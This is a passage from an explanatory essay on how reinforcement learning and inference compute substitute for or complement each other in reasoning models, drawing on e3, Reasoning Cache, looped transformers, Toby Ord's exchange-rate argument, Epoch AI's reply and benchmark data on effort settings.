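Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *e3* on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest. They gave several open models up to 32,000 tokens, around 1.5 to 2 times the budgets used to train them. Accuracy barely changed between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They then showed that a modest amount of extra training could move this plateau without enlarging the model, so the plateau is weaker evidence than it first appears that training limits what longer reasoning can achieve.

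Their explanation starts from a simplified long trace in which a model tries one approach after another, each fails with probability $p$, and the model always recognises a correct answer. The probability that the first $k$ tries all fail is $p^k$. This is the pass@k formula applied within a single trace, with the model checking its own answers, so later tries help little if it can't recognise a correct one. Longer reasoning should therefore help most when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them.

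Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. In Countdown, the model has to combine a list of numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Such an equation is hard to find but easy to check. After RL with budgets of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, the models kept improving when they got 8 to 16 times as many tokens. The other task was multiplying long numbers, where the original model did little checking. Using 16 times the inference compute raised accuracy on this task by at most 2%. Longer reasoning did help after the researchers fine-tuned the same model on worked multiplications that included checks of intermediate results and repeated the RL.

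This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a particular kind of training can raise the returns to inference. The model's size and the task stayed the same, but the benefit of extra tokens grew from almost nothing to a substantial amount. The comparison is imperfect because the worked examples came from a stronger model and might also have taught Llama to multiply better.

The e3 training recipe has three parts:

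- Start from a model that can already check its work on the problems in question.
- Penalise wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones. The penalty lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, including the token that ends the response. Some of that probability moves to continuing, for example with "Wait" and another check. When Setlur and colleagues removed the penalty, the number of attempts per trace and the length of the traces stopped growing.
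- Raise the difficulty of the problems and the token budget together.

The third part matters because a training budget can be too short or too long. A model trained with 4,000 tokens was the best at that length but gained nothing from test budgets of 8,000 to 32,000, since training had penalized traces that needed more than 4,000. Training with 16,000 tokens from the start made learning noisy, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with only 8,000. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained first on easy problems with 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with 16,000.

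They applied the recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and it kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice the token budget used in training. It also used the extra tokens better than a version that researchers made keep reasoning by inserting "Wait", a method called budget forcing. The AIME gain is small in absolute terms, since 8 percentage points is two or three of the contest's 30 problems. On HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. With 32 attempts per problem, the gains shrank to 2.0 points on AIME and 1.2 on HMMT, which suggests that the recipe mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

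Qwen3-1.7B is also hardly bigger than GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. So if Brown was right about GPT-2, it lacked more than size. Qwen3 had been trained on far more text and had already been trained on reasoning.

#### Starting again from a summary

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a model to use far more tokens without writing a longer trace than it had learned to write. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens and writes a summary of a paragraph or two. It then starts again with only the problem and the summary, and might check the earlier answer, refine it or try another approach. Twelve rounds use up to 192,000 tokens.

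This worked even without new training. On the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 17 percentage points as its budget rose from 16,000 to 192,000 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter version, which started from a higher score, gained 12. Almost all of the smaller model's ordinary traces had stopped within 16,000 tokens, so simply raising the limit would have produced a plateau there. The model could still improve by using inference compute in a different way.

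Wu and colleagues then used RL to train the 4B model to reason from summaries, still with 16,000 tokens per trace. At 192,000 tokens, the trained model scored 66.3% on HMMT. The original model scored 39.8% with a single trace and 56.7% with the summary method, so roughly 17 points came from the method and another 10 from the training. With 512,000 tokens, 32 times the 16,000-token budget used in training, the trained model reached nearly 70%. The gap between the trained and untrained models widened as the inference budget grew, as one would expect if this training and inference are complements.

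Ordinary RL had a less consistent effect. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the 4B model in the usual way, with single traces of up to 32,000 tokens, and then let it use the summary method. Their scores make it possible to compare how much the extra inference added before and after that training:

| Test | Gain for the original model, in points | Gain after ordinary RL, in points |
|---|---|---|
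| AIME 2025 | 13.4 (46.0% to 59.4%) | 11.2 (54.8% to 66.0%) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 16.9 (39.8% to 56.7%) | 11.9 (48.3% to 60.2%) |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 5.4 (40.9% to 46.3%) | 11.3 (42.1% to 53.4%) |
| FrontierScience | 6.2 (23.3% to 29.5%) | 12.0 (21.5% to 33.5%) |

IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad mathematics problems, and FrontierScience has problems in physics, chemistry and biology. On these two tests, ordinary RL barely improved the model's single-trace score but roughly doubled the benefit of extra inference. On the two contests, it raised the single-trace score and reduced the benefit. Measuring the gains in odds instead of percentage points doesn't change the direction of any of these results. The comparison is slightly uneven because the RL-trained model had twice as many tokens for its single trace, which left less extra inference to gain from. That might explain the smaller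 gains on the contests, but it makes the larger gains on the other two tests more striking. The same training on the same model can apparently make extra inference more useful on some problems and replace part of it on others.

More training in reasoning can also make a model worse at using the summary method. When Wu and colleagues tried the method with a Qwen model specialised for long reasoning, the relative gain was smaller than with the general-purpose model. The specialised model sometimes ignored the summaries and left key details out of the ones it wrote. The general-purpose model was weaker at mathematics but better at following instructions, and the method depends on both skills.

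Wu and colleagues also tested problems that the original 4B model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. With the summary method and 256,000 tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of these problems in at least one of sixteen runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. So many failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem. The model may need to build on its earlier work instead of starting over each time.

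### Extra computation without extra text

Looped transformers pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Experimenters can set the exact number of passes, which makes it easier to separate the computation a model learned to do from the computation it does during inference.

Early looped language models were hard to train because each loop could enlarge the model's internal state. A state that grows by half on every loop is over 600 times larger after 16 loops. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) prevented this by building the model so that the part of the state carried directly from one loop to the next always shrinks. They then trained models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, using an average of 2 to 12 loops, and tested each with up to 24.

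Extra loops helped until the number was close to the average used in training, and after that they added almost nothing. The same happened in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In one 140-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops, the loss fell from 3.28 with one loop to 2.97 with four, and then only to 2.95 with eight. Prairie and colleagues fitted a law that covers both training and use:

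$$L = E + \frac{X}{N(\mu)^x} + \frac{Y}{D^y} + Z e^{-zt/\mu}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the average number of loops in training and $t$ is the number when the model is used. $N(\mu)$ is how many parameters the model would have if each loop had its own layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. As $t$ grows, the last term vanishes, leaving a floor that only training with more text or more loops can lower. The Train-to-Test laws could be written with or without such a floor, and the data didn't settle which was right. Parcae's floor is better supported because the researchers ran their models well past the point where improvement stopped.

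Since the last term depends on $t/\mu$, a model trained with 12 loops needs three times as many loops as one trained with 4 to get equally close to its floor. It ends up better if the user runs enough loops, but could be worse with only a few. Training depth and inference depth are therefore complements once $t$ is large enough. Going from 4 loops to 12 at inference improves the model trained with 12 a good deal, but has little effect on the one trained with 4.

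Larger training budgets also favoured more loops. For the 140-million-parameter model, the best average number of loops rose from 2 to 10 as training compute rose 64-fold. On a set of language benchmarks, a model without loops scored slightly better than the looped model at the smallest budget (7.9 against 7.6) but worse at the largest (15.0 against 16.2). A developer who added loops as the training budget grew, only to get the most from training, would also end up with a model that uses more inference compute per token.

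The comparison between loops and the tokens of written reasoning has limits. The law predicts loss on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess and need little serial computation. Prairie and colleagues mention earlier looped models that kept improving past their training depth on small synthetic tasks. The floor also depends on the number of loops in training, which isn't the same as the total amount of training. A model trained on more text with the same number of loops would reach a lower loss, but under the law it would stop improving after about as many loops as before.

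### Larger models and equally long traces

Brown's claim is about more capable models in general, and developers often make models more capable by adding parameters. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had distilled all five from R1, its much larger reasoning model, by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning traces.

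The tests used four tasks of adjustable size $n$. The models had to add $n$ numbers, check whether $n$ brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of $n$ binary digits had an odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of $n$. The tests included 100 problems at each size, up to $n = 500$.

Success rates fell roughly exponentially as problem size $n$ grew, in proportion to $e^{-n/\nu}$ above some minimum. On addition, $\nu$ rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. It grew in proportion to $N^{0.69}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (95% credible interval for the exponent 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling $N$ let a model handle sums about 1.6 times as long. On the other tasks, $\nu$ also grew less than proportionally to model size.

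An exponential decline would result if each step of a calculation had the same chance of going wrong and the model never corrected its mistakes. On that reading, the smallest model makes a mistake about once every 26 numbers and the largest about once every 364. This would offer a simple explanation for Brown's claim. A long chain of steps is of little use to a model that usually makes a mistake early on, and better training would help by making each step more reliable. The ability to check and correct steps, which mattered so much in e3, would help for the same reason. The fit alone can't confirm this, since other causes could produce a similar curve.

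Laber and colleagues also found that the number of tokens in correct answers increased with the size of the problem but hardly changed with the size of the model. On the list task, they estimated that this number varied with $N^{-0.03}$, but the interval around the exponent was wide, from −0.32 to 0.25. Across the whole range of model sizes, this means the largest model could use anything from 70% fewer tokens than the smallest to 2.6 times as many. Larger models used slightly more tokens on the bracket task at some settings and possibly slightly fewer on the binary-digit task. These results show no clear saving from larger models, but they don't rule one out.

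If the traces are equally long, one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much compute as one by the smallest model, so the larger model is worth using only where the smaller one fails often enough. As a rough illustration, suppose the probability of success on addition is exactly $e^{-n/\nu}$, attempts are independent, and checking an answer takes no compute. For 50 numbers, the small model needs about 7 attempts on average, while the large model needs slightly more than one, which uses as much compute as 54 small-model attempts. For 200 numbers, the small model needs nearly 2,000 attempts, while the large model uses as much compute as 81 of them. The two use equal compute at about 110 numbers. These assumptions favor the small model, but the result is similar to that of Snell and colleagues. Extra inference can replace a larger model on problems the small one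 sometimes solves, but requires an impractical amount of compute on the rest.

#### Whether the shared teacher explains the lengths

All five models learned to write traces by imitating R1, which could by itself explain why their traces are about equally long. Imitation makes every token of the teacher's text more likely, including the token that ends it. Setlur and colleagues point out that this teaches a model to finish within the lengths it has seen. Even if a 70-billion-parameter model could solve a problem in half the steps, this training would not have taught it to do so. The e3 experiments also show that RL can considerably change a model's trace length without changing its size, so length seems to depend heavily on the later stages of training.

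Laber and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that current training rewards correct answers but not short ones, which is compatible with the effect of a shared teacher. The other is that some tasks need a minimum number of steps, however capable the model. This is plausible for adding a long list of numbers. It is less convincing for finding one item in a list, because the models wrote more for longer lists even though the task doesn't in principle require more written steps.

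Counting only correct answers could also hide a reduction in reasoning length from using a larger model. When a small model solves a large problem, the example may have been unusually easy or the attempt unusually direct. The average leaves out its long, failed traces, so the small model appears to need less reasoning than it does.

Laber and colleagues mention distillation as a possible confound but did not test it. One test could train the same five base models twice, once on traces from a terse teacher and once on traces from a wordy one. If trace length followed the teacher in every case, the flat result would mostly be due to using R1 as the teacher. Another test could train each model with its own RL and no teacher. Until someone runs such an experiment, the shared teacher is probably the main explanation for the similar lengths. It can't explain the difference in ability, because all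 five models imitated the same teacher and the largest could still add lists about 14 times as long as the smallest could.

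## What developers' published performance curves show

Researchers outside the AI companies can't run experiments like these on the largest models, so they rely on the charts that developers choose to publish. The best known are two that OpenAI released in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows o1's accuracy on AIME, the school mathematics contest, against RL compute, and the other shows it against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises along a roughly straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

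### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the two slopes to estimate how much RL compute would match the gains from inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line was about half as steep, the same gain would require twice as many orders of magnitude, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. Similarly, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

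OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes but later published a version with relative numbers, which Ord reproduces. Each axis covers a factor of about 100.

Ord then checked both slopes against other models. For inference, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved at almost exactly the same rate on another version of AIME. So did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This rate is common, but some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly. For RL, the only other training curve Ord had was from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1. Accuracy on that curve rose from about 26% to 88% over three orders of magnitude of RL for o1 and one more for o3.

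A small error in the slope leads to a large error in the estimate when a line is extended over several orders of magnitude. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ord treats the straight lines as the middle of S-curves, and the most common kind of S-curve is straight only if accuracy is measured in log-odds. The table gives the increase in RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% under each assumption.

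| RL results used | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 33% to 66% over a factor of 100 | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o1 and o3, 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000 | 7,400× | 4,500× |

Ord's figure of 10,000 is near the top of this range. The threefold figure varies much less. In all four cases, increasing RL compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing inference compute by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5.

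The o1 charts don't show how long the reasoning traces were at each stage of training. If the traces grew, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, some of the gain in the RL chart came from extra inference compute, and the slope overstates the contribution of RL itself.

#### Comparing successive models

If ten times the RL improves performance as much as three times the inference, a model with ten times the RL should match its predecessor with about a third of the tokens. Ord found this pattern in OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

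The GPT-5 comparison adds little because Ord didn't know how much RL GPT-5 had received, and said only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. The comparison between o1 and o3 is better because the o3 launch chart gives the increase in RL. But new models usually differ in more than RL. If o3 also had better data or a better base model, that would have reduced the tokens needed too, and the extra RL alone would account for less than a factor of three. Ord had made the same point about comparisons between released models.

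### How much Claude gained from longer traces

In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the direct effect of RL from the effect of longer traces. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different trace lengths, using Epoch AI's test results. The distance from Sonnet 3.6's score up to that line shows how much better the new model was with the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from longer traces.

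| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer traces, in points | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest traces had about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers. The 92% for the mock AIME is probably too high, because Sonnet 3.6 scored close to zero on it, and a straight line fits badly there. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer traces still accounted for most of the gain.

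Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had studied the same models and credited RL with about half of the improvement. They compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off, and counted the difference as the effect of RL. But even with reasoning switched off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6 before giving its answer, which Ord's method corrects for.

However, the split also depends on which change is counted first. Ord added the training first, at the old length, and then lengthened the traces. Suppose one instead started by having Sonnet 3.6 write 30 times as much. If that helped only a little, which seems likely for a model without RL on long traces, nearly all of the 34-point gain on MATH would count as the effect of RL. Ord had no score for Sonnet 3.6 with long traces, but Wu and colleagues had all four combinations of training and inference for their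 small model. They found that RL raised the gain from extra inference on some tests and lowered it on others.

The 28-point improvement on MATH required both the training and the extra inference compute. A user who wanted Sonnet 3.7's answers to be as short as Sonnet 3.6's got only 4 to 9 points of the improvement, and the rest came with a higher cost for every answer.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

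Ord argues that companies invested heavily in RL, despite it being a poor substitute for inference, because it used very little compute at first. In his example, RL adds 1% to the compute of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so the tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Getting the same improvement from longer traces would triple the cost of every answer.

This stops working once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. The table continues Ord's example, with pretraining as 1 unit.

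| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimates that each row brings the same benefit as tripling the number of tokens, but that the training compute needed rises from 9% extra to over nine times as much. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. In a post about GPT-5's training, Epoch AI also expected that tripling post-training compute would soon be much like tripling the whole training budget, and concluded that the growth rates at the time probably couldn't last much more than a year.

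The arithmetic is right, but when a developer should stop scaling RL also depends on how much compute it will use for inference. Suppose pretraining and RL have each used 1 unit of compute, and inference over the model's lifetime will use 2. Scaling RL tenfold takes another 9 units and, at Ord's exchange rate, saves about 1.4 units of inference, so it isn't worth doing. If inference will use 20 units, the same increase in RL saves nearly 14 and is worth doing.

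Under the formal models' rule for dividing compute, at Ord's exchange rate, a developer should stop increasing RL compute once it reaches half of inference compute. The developer with 2 units of inference is already at that point. The one with 20 should increase RL to about 4.6 units, which would cut inference to about 9.3. So Ord's stopping point is about right for a company that uses roughly as much compute for inference as for training, but too early for one whose model gets much heavier use.

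#### What a GPT-sized jump would take

Ord also estimated how large an increase in RL compute would match the jump from one of OpenAI's early GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Citing Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, he took a hundredfold increase in training to be worth a thousandfold increase in inference. Doubling those three orders of magnitude to convert from inference to RL gives a millionfold increase. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

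This estimate is much weaker than the exchange rate between RL and inference. Jones's figure for Hex is that 15 times the search matches 10 times the training. This implies 225 times the inference for a hundredfold increase in training, and therefore about 50,000 times the RL. The low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range implies 10,000 times the RL. All of these increases still require a very large amount of compute once RL uses as much as pretraining, but the lowest is a hundredth of Ord's figure. The estimates also combine an exchange rate from board games and pre-2024 language models with one from o1 and o3, and there's no particular reason to expect the two to be compatible.

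Ord's view of how much further RL could be scaled cheaply changed over a few months. In the original version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he expected cheap scaling to end after another tenfold increase. A month later he allowed for a factor of 10 or 100. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session held in February 2026, he thought there was room for about a tenfold increase before RL equalled pretraining. He thought another tenfold increase could follow, because OpenAI had already been able to afford about ten times more pretraining for GPT-4.5. He expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later.

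He did not expect companies to give up on RL. In the same thread he suggested dividing compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2, based on how much doubling each one improves performance. The two exchange rates he used imply the same ratio. He expected pretraining's share to fall as high-quality text runs out.

### Whether more inference can replace training at all

Ord also posted the essay on the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that it considered only the part of the inference curve before it flattens. The commenter granted that extra inference may well be the better use of compute on that part, but argued that training also raises the ceiling on what inference can achieve, so a newer model can do things that an older one couldn't do with any amount of inference. The commenter's example was that GPT-5 with a lot of inference is far better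 than GPT-4 with a lot of inference. The commenter also questioned whether Ord's exchange rate holds for Grok 4, which had perhaps 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version of the same model. By that rate, the earlier version should do equally well with 100 times as much inference.

Ord didn't defend that prediction. He agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer traces, and said that most of RL's benefit comes from this. But he argued that RL doesn't avoid rising costs per answer, because the developer pays for RL once, while longer traces add to the cost of each use. He was responding to people who thought that RL made models much better at a fixed number of tokens, or that token use had gone up once and further gains would come from RL alone.

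The o1 charts can't settle the question of a ceiling, since the inference chart covers a single trained model. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 is more useful. Suppose o3's curve has the same shape as o1's but sits to the left by a factor of three. Then, over the range in the chart,

$$\text{accuracy} = f\left(\log_{10} I + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} R\right)$$

where $R$ is RL compute, $I$ is inference compute per query and $f$ is some increasing function. Under this formula RL and inference are substitutes, and o1 can always catch up by writing three times as much, provided its own curve keeps rising. The commenter's objection is that at some point it won't. Both can be right if the trade works only over a limited range, as in the *GATE* model.

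Ord's exchange rate is therefore most reliable for small steps between models that already have a lot of RL. Applying it to a model with almost none, as in the Grok example, would probably give the wrong answer. Outsiders can't check this, but OpenAI could easily do so with versions of one model saved at different points in its RL training.

By the end of the exchange, Ord and the commenter agreed that RL is valuable largely because it makes longer reasoning useful, and that companies would go on using it. They still disagreed about the benefit of further increases in RL. The commenter thought the next thousandfold increase would bring at least as much benefit as the last one. The commenter expected models to complete longer and more valuable tasks, and customers to pay more for them, though probably still less than for a person's work.

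Ord doubted that most customers would pay for that much more inference. Many people pay about a dollar a day for AI. If a GPT-sized jump takes 1,000 times the inference, the same use would cost them 1,000 dollars a day. He thought ordinary consumers would pay at most about 10 dollars a day in the near future. After one tenfold increase, the compute behind each of their questions could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, roughly threefold a year by his estimate. Some businesses might pay much more, for programming for example, though he was sceptical of that too. Performance curves can't resolve this part of the dispute because they don't show what people will pay.

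### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded to Ord in February 2026 and accepted much of his argument. It agreed that when more inference would let a model solve a task, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It thought Ord might even have understated the returns to inference, since he mostly left out methods such as choosing the best of several attempts. It also agreed that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful, and that harder tasks often need more steps. RL doesn't seem to let a model do many more of those steps in computing a single token, so the extra steps require extra tokens, which cost money to generate.

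Its first objection was that the evidence on RL is thin. Ord had read slopes from a small number of points on charts without numbers on their compute axes, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The labelled version of the o1 charts resolves the problem with the axes, but not the other problems. All the RL curves come from one company and from versions of one mathematics contest. Ord acknowledged that he couldn't check other developers directly, but argued that they probably weren't getting notably better returns because their models were about as good as OpenAI's. However, companies could reach similar results with quite different amounts of RL.

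Epoch AI also expected the returns to RL to have improved since o1 and o3. It pointed to an experiment in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would remove the difference between RL and inference, and the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times as much. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so this is only a possibility. But it would make sense for OpenAI to have wasted some RL compute early on, when RL was a small part of the cost. Developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. They have also done much of their RL training in areas other than mathematics and programming, and a curve for a mathematics contest would mostly not show the resulting gains.

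The shallow slope may also have a cause that would make it easier to improve. Ord linked the slope to how little a model learns from each unit of RL compute, since a long attempt may earn only a single score. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that if this disadvantage were constant, it would shift the RL line sideways without making it less steep. The disadvantage has to grow during training to change the slope.

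Ord agreed and suggested that growing traces could be the reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows in the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with traces of constant length. The argument is rough, as Ord said, but it implies that a developer could get a steeper slope by keeping traces short during RL.

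#### Falling costs

Epoch AI also replied that inference for a new capability gets cheaper, even if it is expensive at first. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low reasoning setting with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months. That is a little over fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

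Several changes contribute to the fall. Developers distil large models into smaller ones and find ways to run the same model with less computation, and chips get cheaper. Models can also learn to write less, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A task that costs 50,000 dollars when a model can first do it would cost 500 dollars two years later at the fastest rate, and 2,000 dollars at the slowest.

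Epoch AI was cautious about how long the fall in cost would last. Some abilities may need a minimum model size, and distilled models tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks, so the measurements may overstate the fall.

The FrontierMath result is also hard to explain with Ord's exchange rate alone. At that rate, cutting tokens by a factor of 8.6 would take about 74 times as much RL. OpenAI may have increased RL that much between the two models, but it seems more likely that a larger or better base model accounts for much of the reduction. The result is good evidence that training in the broad sense can replace a large amount of inference, though it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

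Ord and Epoch AI mostly addressed different questions about cost. Ord examined the cost of pushing the best models further, while Epoch AI examined how the price of something models can already do changes over time. Each new capability could cost more than the last when it first appears and still become cheap within two years. Someone who always wants the best available model would then keep paying Ord's higher costs, while someone with a fixed task would benefit from the falling prices Epoch AI described.

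### Curves from 2026

The steeper slope that Epoch AI cited comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing RL. The paper fitted an S-curve to each run and examined how design choices affected both the run's efficiency and the level at which its performance flattened. A training recipe can have a steep slope in the middle of its curve and still level off soon afterwards, so a steeper slope doesn't guarantee that more RL will keep improving performance. The straight part of the o1 chart could also level off, so it isn't safe to extend it across another six orders of magnitude, as Ord's millionfold estimate does.

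Meta published RL curves for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rising linearly with the logarithm of the amount of RL. Accuracy also rises smoothly on problems the model hadn't trained on. In the chess experiments, by contrast, RL left pass@16 almost flat in the larger models, but those experiments didn't measure it on the training problems.

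These curves don't show whether the two-to-one ratio still holds. Meta measured RL in training steps, not compute, and a step uses more compute when traces are longer. Calculating the ratio would also require an inference curve for the same model on the same test, with a known range of compute. The evidence for the ratio therefore still comes from OpenAI's charts from 2024 and 2025.

Muse Spark shows that RL can help in ways other than making traces longer. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing more. With more RL, it learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then its traces grew again as performance rose further. If the penalty keeps traces shorter throughout training, it should also reduce the growing compute per step that may have made o1's RL slope so shallow, although Meta gives no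 figures for this.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. Some improve with extra inference compute only up to the most they used on any one task in training, while others keep improving beyond that amount. He argues that some models are now of the second kind, as Setlur and colleagues' small model was in the e3 experiments, and that companies are still getting better at producing them. He expects further gains to come partly from better handling of long texts and from several copies of a model working together. If he is right, the inference ceiling depends on how a developer trains and runs a model as well as on how much compute goes into RL, and the older curves may put it too low.

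In a 2026 comment, Ord pointed out that published inference curves usually stop before a model runs out of room for its reasoning trace, which for GPT-5.6 Sol happens at 1 million tokens. Beyond that, the model has to continue from a compressed version of its earlier work. Ord guessed that the curve would have a slightly lower slope from that point on. RL would then look somewhat better compared with inference scaling, even if the returns to RL stayed the same.

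## Token use and prices of released models, and what forecasters infer

Commercial models with several effort settings give outsiders a rough inference curve for a fixed amount of training. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each setting on the same collection of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' page on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists five settings:

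| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium increased token use by 77% and the score by 9 points, or about 11 points per doubling of tokens. From medium to max, token use tripled and the score rose by 5 points, or about 3 points per doubling. Artificial Analysis reports that an average task cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max.

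Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 covers a wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, with scores of 58 and 66. Going from xhigh to max raised the score by one point and the cost by 38%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has the highest score on the current index, 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The model wrote 275 million tokens to reach that score, and each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), from the French IT news site LeMagIT, the model is worth using only at high effort because it is less efficient at the medium and low settings.

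Fable 5.2's apparent one-point decline came from a change in the index. On a version from a week after the first test, Fable 5.1 scored 53 instead of 66. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several more tests in October. Scores and costs are therefore comparable only within one version of the index.

The benefit of extra reasoning also varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Fifteen percent of the current index comes from a test of factual knowledge, where extra reasoning can do little. Effort seems to matter much more on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. For Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a gap of 407 Elo points between the lowest and highest settings, and the highest used about eight times as many tokens. A gap of that size means odds of about ten to one that work done at the highest setting would be judged better.

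Output tokens are an incomplete measure of inference compute on such tests because many of the tasks require the model to work as an agent, using files and tools over many steps and rereading earlier material. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra processed about 31 input tokens for every output token, and Fable 5.2 processed about 103. Most of this rereading takes little compute because the provider caches (stores) the results of processing the text the first time.

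Effort settings can also help test whether training makes inference more useful. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times the training compute and scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but that factor is unreliable because each model's rate of gain comes from only two effort settings. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Wu and colleagues' small model showed the same mixed pattern.

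### Cheaper for a fixed score, dearer for the best one

Fable 5.1 outscored its predecessor, Fable 5, at a lower cost, but its best performance was more expensive. At xhigh effort, it scored 65 for 2.72 dollars per task, compared with 62 for 3.14 dollars for Fable 5 at max effort. At max, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%.

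As a made-up example, suppose last year's best model scored 60 using 80,000 tokens per task, and each doubling of tokens adds 3 points. A new model needs a quarter of the tokens for any given score, so it reaches 60 with 20,000. Three more doublings, to 160,000 tokens, raise its score to 69. At $50 per million tokens for both models, the price of a score of 60 has fallen from $4 to $1, while the price of the best available score has risen from $4 to $8.

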